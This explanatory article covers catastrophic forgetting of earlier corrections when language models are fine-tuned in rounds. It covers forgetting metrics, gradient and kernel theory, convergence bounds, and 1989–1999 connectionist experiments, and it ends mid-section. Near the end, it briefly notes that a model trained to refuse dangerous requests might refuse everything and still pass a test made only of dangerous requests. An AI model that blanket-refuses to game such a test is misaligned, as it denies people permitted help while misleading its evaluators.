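# Catastrophic forgetting of earlier corrections during sequential fine-tuning

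## Corrections, rounds of training and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, fast loss of earlier learning that can occur when a neural network trains on something new. Researchers described it in 1989 in very small networks, and the older literature calls it catastrophic interference. It matters for language models because developers usually train them in rounds, each starting where the last one stopped. A round that fixes one fault changes the same weights that store the earlier fixes.

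Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, first to favour more helpful answers and then to favour less harmful ones. Using pairs of answers kept out of training, they counted how often the model leaned towards the better answer more than it had before the first round (50% means no net change). The helpfulness score rose to 66.1% after the first round and fell to 55.4% after the second, a loss of about two thirds of the improvement. Nobody had trained the model to be unhelpful. The two data sets shared less than 1% of their prompts, and the researchers found no pair of answers that the two sets ranked in opposite orders. Other combinations of goals in the study lost less, and some gained.

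### How training changes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe that turns a text and those weights into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is a measure of how bad the model's outputs are on some examples. In the simplest case it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. A gradient step works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss on the current examples, and moves all the weights a little that way:

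new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The loss in that line covers only the examples the model is currently training on. If none of them come from an earlier round, the loss does not penalise a step that damages what the model learned in that round.

Pretraining repeats this step over a very large body of text and gives a model most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it comes in several kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

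LoRA can carry out any of these with fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. The model then runs on the sum of the original weights and the addition, and forgetting can still occur, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *HyperRepair*.

Developers now run many such rounds in sequence. The technical report for the Chinese model *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT followed by RL for reasoning, RL for multi-step work with tools, and a general round of RL. A final distillation stage, in which the model learns to imitate other models' outputs, serves to limit the loss of abilities during the earlier rounds. Nvidia ordered the RL stages for its model *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) mainly to limit catastrophic forgetting.

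### What a later round can damage

Here, a correction is a change in behaviour that a developer runs one round of training to produce. It can be as small as fixing one wrong answer. In *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), the researchers collect the questions that a model gets wrong on a new task, fine-tune on one of them at a time for a fixed number of steps, and check which older examples the updated model has forgotten. Commercial corrections tend to be bigger. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) describe an automated system that sorts a deployed model's failures by type and builds a training set to fix them. Corrected examples make up 40 to 60% of the set, and inputs that are easily confused with these but have a different right answer make up 25 to 35%. The remaining 10 to 20% is replay, meaning old training examples mixed in to limit forgetting.

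Researchers can test whether a correction survived on the corrected examples themselves, on similar inputs that the training never included, or by measuring the model's general ability. The results can differ greatly.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested all of these in *RESCUE*. Their method searches for the small set of internal units behind a recurring error and switches them off. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this raised accuracy on one family of arithmetic problems from 0% to 91%. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the reasoning the same, switching off the same units raised accuracy from 0% to only 23%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on a different family of problems rose from 6% to 95%, and on its reworded version from 26% to 92%. Retesting only the original examples would have made both corrections look successful.

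Fine-tuning can reduce general ability even when the training data come from the subject being tested. Liu and colleagues also used ordinary LoRA to fine-tune Llama on a mixed set of problems it had got wrong from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths. Accuracy on GSM8K as a whole fell from 73% to 50%, and the average over eight other benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 56.6%. When they instead trained only the weights behind the errors, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 77% and the average over the others fell by about a point.

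### The table of scores

To follow corrections over several rounds, a developer needs to retest all of them after every round. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set the results out as a table. Its entry R(i, j) is the score on correction j after round i. (They wrote of tasks rather than corrections, but the arithmetic is the same.) Here is an invented example with three corrections, A, B and C, one per round:

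| | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 95 | | |
| After round 2 | 88 | 94 | |
| After round 3 | 80 | 91 | 96 |

Each column, read from top to bottom, shows the history of one correction. A has lost 95 − 80 = 15 points and B has lost 94 − 91 = 3. C is left out because no later round has followed it, so average forgetting is (15 + 3) / 2 = 9 points. The plain average of the last row is 89, which looks fine even though A has been losing seven or eight points a round.

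In general, after T rounds:

average forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × the sum, over j = 1 to T − 1, of (best earlier score on j − R(T, j))

backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × the sum, over j = 1 to T − 1, of (R(T, j) − R(j, j))

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks, and it is positive when they improve. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the formula, which subtracts the score straight after the round that taught the task from the final score. In the invented example it comes to −9, the same figure with the sign reversed, because each correction scored highest straight after the round that taught it.

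A task's score can peak in a later round than the one that trained it. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), the source of the formula for average forgetting, gives the example of a first task that scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four rounds. Backward transfer compares the final score with the first and records a loss of 0.2. Average forgetting compares it with the best earlier score and records a loss of 0.3, because the second round improved the task before later rounds made it worse. When later rounds sometimes help a correction and sometimes harm it, average forgetting better reflects how much was lost.

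A model that does not change forgets nothing, so a low forgetting figure on either measure means little unless the model also learned the new corrections. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also report intransigence, which is the score of a model trained on all the data together minus the score of the model trained in rounds, both measured on the newest task.

There is no agreed threshold at which forgetting becomes catastrophic. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the term for "large negative backward transfer" without saying how large. In one of their experiments, a small network learned twenty tasks in turn, each a set of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass over each task's data and −0.40 with five, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. The same network can therefore forget mildly or severely on the same tasks, depending on how long it trains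 on each one.

In a real case of correction, Liu and colleagues repaired five families of errors one after another and retested all five after each repair, with the units behind the errors switched off.

| Qwen3-8B, % right | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after its own round | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 76 |
| After all five rounds | 99 | 99 | 89 | 91 | 76 |

Backward transfer for Qwen is (6 − 1 − 8 − 3) / 4 = −1.5 points. The same calculation for Llama gives −4.5. Both are small, but the Qwen average partly masks forgetting because a six-point gain on the first repair offsets most of an eight-point loss on the third.

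### Single items, lucky guesses and margins

Gains and losses also cancel within each score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After another round of training, it gets 50 of those 800 wrong and 50 of the other 200 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, so the scores in the table don't reveal the 50 new errors.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that such losses do not average out, since knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They count flips instead, a flip being a single test item that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two versions of a model. Forgetting F is the share of all items that go from right to wrong, and their version of backward transfer, BT, is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy reveals only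 the difference between them:

accuracy before − accuracy after = F − BT

Atreja and colleagues build the same idea into their system as a rule that rejects a retrained model if it gets more than two previously correct test items wrong. They chose a fixed count over a percentage because a percentage would allow more failures on a larger test.

On multiple-choice tests, some flips happen by chance, because a model can guess right the first time and wrong the second without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess, and on average there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 failed ones. If the accuracy is a, the share of lucky answers is therefore (1 − a) / (k − 1). They multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong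 answers after it to estimate the share of flips due to chance. They then subtract this estimate from F, setting any negative result to zero.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and no item improves. Raw forgetting is 10 points. The share of items answered correctly by luck beforehand is 0.2 / 3, or 6.7%, and the chance term is (0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2 points. Subtracting it leaves 8 points of forgetting. The paper gives "about 6%" for the same example, which does not follow from its own formula. Harmon and colleagues kept that figure in the version published at ICLR 2026.

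The formula may also correct too little. Multiplying by 0.3 is right only if lucky guesses are no more likely than other items to go wrong the second time. But a model that guessed on a question once will often have to guess again, and a guess among four options is wrong three times in four. If the model guessed again on all the lucky items, chance would produce 0.067 × 0.75, or 5 points of right-to-wrong flips, while the formula allows for only 2. Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against a stricter one, which uses repeated runs and counts an item only when two runs agree. The two measures rose and fell together closely across the benchmarks. This is good evidence that the measure ranks models sensibly, but weaker evidence for the exact size of any one figure.

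The way a test reads answers can also create flips. Some coding models that Harmon and colleagues examined gave the right answer inside a snippet of program code, where the automatic marking missed it. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model trained on logic, then mathematics, then code. Its apparent forgetting on one reasoning benchmark mainly reflected whether a response contained the one line that the marking program reads. Its apparent gains on two others came mostly from a switch to an answer format that their markers could recognise. (Even a genuine flip may mean that the model no longer expresses something it still stores.)

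Scoring answers only as right or wrong can hide partial forgetting. An answer's margin is how much more probable the model makes the wanted answer than the most probable alternative, and an item changes from right to wrong only when its margin falls below zero. Bhandari and colleagues tracked a related quantity, which is how much further the trained model separates the better answer from the worse one than the original model did. On helpfulness, the average fell by 69% during the harmlessness round, from 0.731 to 0.228. Accuracy in the same experiment, which fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, depends only on whether that quantity is above or below zero for each pair of answers. A correction can therefore lose much of its margin in one round and still pass its test, which leaves it closer to failing in the next.

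## Theory of how training on one example changes the answers to others

A model answers every question with the same weights, so a training step on one example usually changes its answers to others. If the step is small, a short calculation gives the size and direction of the change.

### A single gradient step

Let f(A) be the model's output on an input A, and suppose that the output is a single number. Its gradient, written ∇f(A), is a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. If training moves the weights by a small amount Δw, then

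change in f(A) ≈ ∇f(A) · Δw

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Now suppose that the training example is a different one, B, and that the loss is half the squared error, where the error is the target minus the output. A gradient step then moves the weights by

Δw = η × (error on B) × ∇f(B)

where η is the learning rate. Putting the second line into the first gives

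change in f(A) ≈ η × (error on B) × ∇f(A) · ∇f(B)

The final inner product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of A and B. It is large when the same weights strongly influence both outputs. In the last layer, it is the overlap between the hidden activations for A and B, which researchers were already trying to reduce in early networks. The calculation is first-order, meaning it treats the gradients as fixed while the weights change.

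To see whether the change is harmful, compare the gradients of the two losses instead of the two outputs:

change in loss on A ≈ −η × ∇loss(A) · ∇loss(B)

If the inner product is positive, the step on B improves A too. If it is negative, the step damages A, and if it is zero, a small enough step leaves A alone. (Researchers have measured cosines near zero between the gradients of some alignment objectives. That implies little interference from one small step, but a training round has many steps and the gradients change along the way.)

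Once the model has learned a correction perfectly, any movement in its answer, up or down, increases the squared error in proportion to the square of the movement. The formula predicts no change in this case because the gradient of the loss is zero at its minimum. With a margin, the direction of movement still matters, since a later step can raise the margin as well as lower it.

### Two corrections in a model with two weights

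In a linear model, the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its gradient with respect to the weights is the input (x₁, x₂). Training doesn't change this gradient, so the first-order formula is exact.

Start with both weights at zero. Correction A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, and the smallest change that fits it gives w = (1, 0). Correction B has the input (0.6, 0.8) and the target −1. The model currently answers 0.6, so the error is −1.6. Because the input has length 1, the smallest change that removes the error is the error times the input:

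w = (1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The kernel of A and B is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so A's answer changes by −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96. It falls from 1 to 0.04, which undoes nearly all of the first correction.

The two corrections are compatible. The weights (1, −2) give 1 on A and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on B. Training on B did not reach them because they are further away than (0.04, −1.28), and B's loss contains nothing about A. Going through both corrections a second time helps:

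| After training on | Weights | Answer on A (target 1) | Answer on B (target −1) | Distance from (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 | 1.2 |
| A again | (1, −1.28) | 1 | −0.424 | 0.72 |
| B again | (0.6544, −1.7408) | 0.6544 | −1 | 0.432 |

A's error after the second pass is 0.3456, which is 0.96 × 0.36. The factor 0.36 is 0.6², the squared cosine of the angle between the two inputs, and each further pass multiplies the error by the same factor. The last column shrinks at every step, including the one that undid A's correction. So a model can forget a correction while its weights move closer to a solution that fits all the examples.

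A learner that works by elimination would never have made the mistake. It starts with every possible pair of weights and discards each pair that an example contradicts. Correction A leaves the pairs on the line w₁ = 1, and correction B leaves one point on that line, (1, −2). The learner can't repeat its error on A because every remaining pair fits A.

Gradient training keeps one point instead of the set of hypotheses that survive elimination. After correction A, that point is (1, 0), with nothing to show that the 1 has to stay while the 0 can change. But with elimination, one wrong label can rule out every hypothesis, and nobody can write down the surviving set for a network with billions of weights.

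Some training methods partly restore the missing constraint. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) analyse two of them in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. Gradient episodic memory, proposed by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, keeps some old examples and alters a step when its gradient has a negative inner product with theirs. Orthogonal gradient descent stores the output gradients of old examples and removes any component along them from each new step. In the example above, it would store (1, 0) for A and remove that direction from B's gradient, leaving (0, 0.8). Training on B would then change only w₂ and end at (1, −2), without changing the answer to A.

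### Many rounds of training

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) extends this picture to linear models with any number of weights and to tasks with many examples each. It assumes that the model has more weights than a task needs, so infinitely many settings of the weights solve the task, and these form a flat space like the line w₁ = 1. Gradient descent that starts from the previous weights and runs to convergence ends at the point in that space nearest to where it started. Each round is therefore a projection, and a sequence of rounds is known as alternating projections. When every task is a single example, this sequence is also the method that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations.

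If some weights w* solve all the tasks, then

(weights after the round) − w* = P × ((weights before the round) − w*)

where P is the projection for that round's task. A projection never lengthens anything, so the distance to w* never grows. Forgetting can still be severe. Evron and colleagues define it as the average squared error on all the tasks seen so far, and they scale the data and w* so that it lies between 0 and 1. Their worst-case results depend heavily on the order of the tasks:

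- If each task appears once, in an order that an adversary chooses, forgetting can come as close to 1 as the adversary likes, given enough tasks. The construction keeps neighbouring tasks similar, so that no round brings the weights much closer to w*, and it places most of the earlier tasks almost at right angles to the last one.
- If T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, the worst-case forgetting after k rounds is at most T²/√k and also at most T²(d − r)/2k, where d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent constraints in any task. It is at least about T²/65k. These bounds need three or more tasks and more than T cycles.
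- If each round picks a task at random, with repeats allowed, the expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is now the average number of constraints.

So in this setting, repetition or randomness makes forgetting fade away without any special method to prevent it. But a bound that grows with the number of weights is useless for a language model, which has billions of them.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They proved that a round of training is equivalent to one gradient step on a modified loss, so they could apply results about ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For random orders, this gave a bound proportional to 1/k^(1/4), however many weights the model has. The bound also holds when the tasks are shuffled and each appears only once, so random order prevents catastrophic forgetting even without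 repetition. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) improved the rate to 1/√k in both cases.

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, achieved a 1/k rate by either penalizing movement away from the previous weights, with a penalty that grows each round, or taking fewer training steps each round than in the last. They also showed that no method can beat 1/k in the worst case when tasks are drawn at random and can repeat.

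Plain training achieves the same rate. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) gives a proof for the randomised Kaczmarz method that came from two AI models, Gemini Deep Think and ChatGPT Pro. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) later proved the rate another way and gave an explicit bound on forgetting. The bound is 10/k when forgetting is measured as half the squared error and the data and w* are scaled as before.

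*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of always training next on the task that would move the weights furthest. On random data and on an image-classification problem, this order reduced the average loss faster than random orders did. But it can do worse than a random order. For some specially constructed sets of tasks, a single pass leaves a loss that does not approach zero as the number of tasks grows. Allowing tasks to repeat removes this problem.

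| Order of tasks | Worst-case forgetting after k rounds (constants left out) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each once, adversarial order | Approaches the maximum | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Each once, furthest task next | Can stay above a fixed level | Tsipory and colleagues |
| Each once, shuffled | 1/√k | Attia and colleagues |
| Fixed cycle of T tasks | Between T²/k and T³/k | Evron and colleagues, 2022 and 2025 |
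| Random, with repeats | 1/k | Schliserman and Koren |

(The upper limit for cycles comes from later work that the 2025 paper lists, and it improves on the T²/√k of 2022.)

These results offer little reassurance to a developer who runs only a few rounds. Forgetting can never exceed 0.5 on the scale of the 10/k bound, so the bound gives no information until the twenty-first round. Developers also don't choose their corrections at random from a fixed collection. And all of the bounds assume that some setting of the weights satisfies every task. If two corrections conflict, no such setting exists, and no order of training can satisfy both. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) drops that assumption, and its analysis includes the squared distance between the best weights for an earlier task and the best weights for each later one.

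### Similar tasks and conflicting answers

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, but very wide ones can behave almost as if they were. In this NTK regime the gradients ∇f(x) hardly change during training, and the network acts like a linear model that has ∇f(x) as its input in place of x. Doan and colleagues used this to derive a formula for forgetting in networks. For a task A followed by one other task B, it gives the limit

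forgetting of A ≤ (scale of A's gradients)² × cos²θ × (length of the weight change for B)²

Here forgetting is the total squared change in the answers on A, and θ is the smallest angle between the space that A's gradients span and the space that B's span. In the two-weight example, the limit is 1 × 0.36 × 1.6² = 0.9216, which equals the squared change in A's answer, 0.96².

The cosine comes from Doan and colleagues' NTK overlap matrix, which compares the main gradient directions of the two tasks. They conclude that forgetting gets worse as tasks become more alike. Evron and colleagues (2022) dispute this, arguing that the limit is loose. If two tasks are nearly identical and the same weights solve both, learning A teaches the model most of B, so learning B changes the weights little and causes little forgetting of A. They find that after one pass through two tasks, forgetting is worst at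 intermediate angles between them and absent at 0° and 90°. Small angles become the worst only after many repeats, because each pass at a small angle removes little of the remaining error.

The disagreement arises from different assumptions about the second task's targets. Suppose the cosine between the inputs of A and B in the two-weight model is 0.99 instead of 0.6. If the weights (1, −2) still solve both corrections, B's target is 0.71, and training on B after A lowers A's answer from 1 to only 0.72. If B's target stays at −1, A's answer drops to −0.97. The joint solution is then about (1, −14.1), and Evron and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the length of w*.

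Corrections to language models can easily be of the second kind. For example, a developer may want a model to refuse a dangerous request but answer a harmless one that shares most of its words. This is a reason to train on easily confused inputs together, as the system in *Pioneer Agent* does, so that the loss in every round includes both sides of the distinction.

### Tests on language models

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the first-order approach on open language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In their main set-up, they used LoRA to teach a model 320 facts, each linking an invented name to one of four labels, and then taught it 128 more. They tracked the margins of 64 facts from the first batch, measured as differences in log-probability. A fact counted as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check during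 the second round, which usually lasted 40 steps. In another set-up, they tracked true facts that the model already knew, and the second round taught it false statements about other subjects.

They measured how the margins respond instead of relying on gradients alone. They first found eight directions in which small changes to the weights strongly affect the margins. They then nudged the weights along each direction, replayed the same training batches and recorded how far every margin moved. They used these measurements to predict the effect of new combinations of nudges. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.974 to 0.998 across six models. It was only 0.057 for randomly chosen directions, because the effects were smaller than the numerical noise.

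Even so, five forecasts of forgetting that Su and Zhang had registered in advance failed. The high correlations apply to small changes in the weights, and forgetting involves larger ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the models, losing a single fact took a change about 18 times larger than the largest one they had checked. They also proved that even perfect accuracy near the starting weights is not enough to predict forgetting, because two systems can behave identically there and still have completely different chances of forgetting further away.

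They therefore set a more modest goal, which was an upper limit on the chance of forgetting each fact. (Earlier forecasting methods, such as the one in *What Will My Model Forget?*, rank examples by risk without giving such a limit.) They begin with one reference run of the second round. Other runs see the training batches in a different order, so a fact's margin wanders around its path in the reference run. Let a be the distance between the lowest point of that path and a boundary just above zero. By a standard inequality for random processes, the chance that the margin ever crosses the boundary is at most

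exp(−(a − R)² / (2 × (V + c × (a − R)/3)))

Here V is an estimate of the total variance of the margin's wandering, and c is the furthest that one step can push it.

A response coefficient is the amount by which a nudge at one step moves the margin at a later step. The inequality uses the coefficients for the end of the run, but a margin may cross the boundary earlier, when the coefficients are different. The coefficient-change term, R, is an upper limit on the resulting error, so Su and Zhang subtract it from the distance a.

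With invented values of a = 1, V = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.25% when R is 0 to 28% when R is 0.6. Once R reaches a, the formula gives no limit.

Su and Zhang certified a fact as safe when its limit was below 5%, and then checked the limits against new runs, usually 32 for each condition. (A condition is one combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed.) They tried both the complete formula and a simplified one that sets R to zero:

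| | Simplified bound (R = 0) | Complete bound |
|---|---|---|
| Facts certified, of those that survived the reference run | 81.0% | 23.8% |
| Conditions in which forgetting significantly exceeded the limit | 14 of 112 | 0 of 112 |
| Times a run forgot a certified fact | 344 of 118,928 | 0 of 34,256 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all of which had R ≥ a. On those facts, the final margin varied between runs a median of 14.6 times as much as the model predicted.

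This suggests that the complete bound held mainly because it does not certify facts for which the first-order model breaks down. Su and Zhang checked this with another version of the bound, which uses the right coefficients at each time and so does not need R. It still failed in five conditions, again only on facts where R was at least a. A large R means that a fact's response to nudges changes a great deal during training, so a linear model fitted to one run predicts other runs poorly. However, requiring R to be below a is very cautious. More than half of the facts that the simplified bound certified in the earlier conditions had an R of at least a, and most of these survived every run.

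The evidence for the complete bound is stronger than the evidence about where the simplified one fails. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern in R only after seeing some of the results. They then registered two tests with 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them, but the simplified bound failed on just three facts, too few to confirm the pattern with much confidence. The checks on individual facts are also weak, because a fact with a 5% limit counted as a failure only if at least 8 of 32 runs forgot it.

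The measurements for one condition take as much compute as 38 ordinary runs (the median for 40 steps), so for a single repair, training the model and retesting it takes less compute. Su and Zhang think the bounds are more useful when a developer repeats the same update many times, for example to adapt a shared model for different users. All of their results are for LoRA with plain SGD. Under Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and is more commonly used for language models, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

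## Experiments on small networks, 1989 to 1999

Most of the researchers who first measured catastrophic forgetting were psychologists testing neural networks as models of human memory. In their very simple networks, which they called connectionist, a layer of input units fed a layer of hidden units, which fed a layer of output units, and each connection had a weight. Each unit had an activation, usually between 0 and 1, that depended on the activations and weights feeding into it. The researchers trained the networks with backpropagation, which is still used to train language models and works backwards from the errors at the output to find the gradient for each weight.

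Researchers knew that new learning could disturb old learning in small networks, but few had checked how badly before McCloskey and Cohen did in their 1989 book chapter, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks: The Sequential Learning Problem*. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) quotes their complaint that others described interference "as if it were mild and/or readily avoided".

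### Sums learned and lost

In their first experiment, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on addition. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network and described it in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a sum had 12 input units, and the other four input units specified the operation. A digit switched on three neighbouring units, so 1 used the second, third and fourth, and 2 used the third, fourth and fifth. The output used the same code for the tens and ones digits of the answer.

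The network first learned 17 "ones" facts, which are all the sums of two digits from 1 to 9 that include a 1. Training continued until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes. The network then trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. To score each output, McCloskey and Cohen added up the squared differences between it and the pattern for each possible answer. They counted the output as correct if the total was smallest for the correct answer, even if the output was some way from the target.

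| Passes through the twos facts | Ones facts right, original | Ones facts right, rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57% | 54% |
| 2 | 30% | not given |
| 5 | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | not given |
| 15 | 0% | not given |
| 40 | not given | 12.5% |

The original figures from five passes onwards come from French's review, which describes a different test that requires every output unit to be within 0.5 of its target. That may be why the original network seems to have lost everything while the rebuilt one still got about one fact in eight right. Either way, most of the forgetting happened in the first two passes.

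The sums 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 were in both sets, so the network was trained on them throughout. McCloskey and Cohen found that performance even on these sums got much worse at the start of the second round. The gradient formulas explain how this can happen. The network's error on 2 + 1 was initially close to zero, so that sum contributed almost nothing to the first weight updates. Large errors on the other sums in the second set changed weights that 2 + 1 also used. The gradient from 2 + 1 began to correct the network's answer only after that answer had become wrong.

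The input coding made interference likely. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 each switch on seven input units and share six of them, so the cosine between the two inputs is 6/7, or about 0.86. Training on 2 + 5 therefore also pushes the network towards answering 7 to 1 + 5, where the correct answer is 6.

### The same word lists for people and networks

To compare networks directly with people, McCloskey and Cohen used an experiment by Barnes and Underwood (1959). Its subjects learned a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Psychologists call this an A-B, A-C design, because each stimulus A has the response B on one list and C on the other. The subjects gradually forgot the first list as they practised the second, but still remembered about half of it at the end.

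McCloskey and Cohen gave their network each syllable together with a context pattern that identified the list. The two lists therefore did not contradict each other, and a network trained on both at once learned every pair. When the network trained on one list and then the other, it lost almost all of the first. People given the same amount of practice on the second list still remembered half of the first. Given a syllable and the context pattern for the first list, the network tended to produce something close to the word from the second.

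O'Reilly and McClelland redraw the two sets of curves side by side, with 20 trials for people and 50 for the network. The speeds of forgetting are hard to compare because a trial for a person is not equivalent to a pass of gradient training. The amounts remembered at the end are a better comparison. By then, both the people and the network had learned the second list, but only the network had forgotten the first.

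French's review suggests that rats may sometimes forget as completely as the network did. In one experiment, rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first, as though nothing of the original training remained. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly, so the order of training mattered, as it had in the network.

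### Changes that did not help

McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained longer on the first list, froze some of the weights, and set the output targets at 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. None of these changes reduced the interference to the level seen in people.

Later work helps explain some of these failures. Hetherington and Seidenberg tried 13, 25 and 50 hidden units in their rebuilt network and found much the same forgetting each time. Extra units add capacity, but nothing in ordinary training confines the new facts to those units or protects the old weights.

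Lowering the learning rate was not enough to solve McCloskey and Cohen's problem. A lower rate makes each step smaller, but the network needs more steps to learn the second list. In the linear models of the previous section, training to convergence produces the same weights for any learning rate low enough to be stable. However, O'Reilly and McClelland list slower learning among the things that reduce interference, so the rate can matter in nonlinear networks or when training stops early.

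Extra practice on the first list fails for another reason. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, notes that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as fast as one trained 100 times. Once the outputs are near their targets, the error is close to zero and further passes hardly change the weights. (This result may not carry over to language models. Their usual loss keeps falling as the right answer becomes more probable, so longer training can still widen a margin.)

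Freezing protects only the frozen weights. The answer to an old item also depends on the unfrozen weights, which still change during training on the second list.

### Telling old items from new ones

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied a different ability, recognising whether an item was on a list. He used networks that learn to reproduce their input. An item counts as old if the output closely matches the input, and as new otherwise.

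Ratcliff trained small and larger networks on items in sequence. A single trial on new material caused a significant loss of the old, and the networks often responded to an old item with a blend of the old and new items. Adding hidden units did not help. The larger networks retained items learned in groups (A and B together, then C and D together) better than items learned one at a time, though the losses were still heavy. If the same holds for language models, a developer with many small corrections would do better to train on them together than one by one.

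The second problem was that the networks became worse at telling old items from new ones as they learned more, sometimes after improving at first. By contrast, McClelland and Chappell (1998), in *Familiarity Breeds Differentiation*, describe how repeated exposure makes people better at both recognising items they have seen and rejecting those they have not. Ratcliff added output units meant to respond only to old items, but they came to respond to everything. Adding a context pattern did not help either.

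Sharkey and Sharkey (1995) analysed a similar failure, which they called catastrophic remembering. French's review explains that a network that learns to copy enough patterns eventually learns to copy any pattern. It then reproduces new items as well as old ones, so comparing its output with its input no longer shows whether it has seen an item before. This network would get a perfect score on a test of only the old items. Similarly, a language model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests by refusing everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous requests.

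### Overlap between hidden activations

French argued that catastrophic forgetting occurs because different items activate the same hidden units. This sharing also lets a network generalise to new inputs. A lookup table stores each entry separately, so it avoids the forgetting, but it cannot generalise to inputs it does not contain.

To measure the sharing, French took the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaged these over all the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is

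(0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3

The kernel for the last layer multiplies the two activations instead of taking the smaller one. Since activations are never negative, both measures are zero exactly when no unit is active for both items.

French's remedy, activation sharpening, makes a few hidden units very active for each item and quietens the others. Each training step begins by choosing the k most active units and calculating new activations:

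new activation = old activation + α × (1 − old activation), for the chosen units

new activation = old activation − α × old activation, for all the others

Here α is the sharpening factor, which French set at 0.2. The algorithm uses the difference between the old and new activations as an error and adjusts the weights between the input and hidden layers to reduce it. It then runs an ordinary step of backpropagation.

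Two invented patterns, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5), have an overlap of 0.45. Sharpening one unit in each gives the targets (0.68, 0.4, 0.4, 0.32) and (0.4, 0.68, 0.32, 0.4), which have an overlap of 0.36. Repeated sharpening would push the overlap towards zero. In French's own example above, both patterns are strongest on the third unit, so the same calculation lowers the overlap only from 0.30 to 0.29. The method works well only if different items come to activate different units most strongly.

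French tested it on a network with eight units in each layer. The network learned eleven associations, then one new one, and he counted how many further training cycles it needed to relearn one of the first eleven. These are averages over twenty runs, each of which he stopped at 500 cycles:

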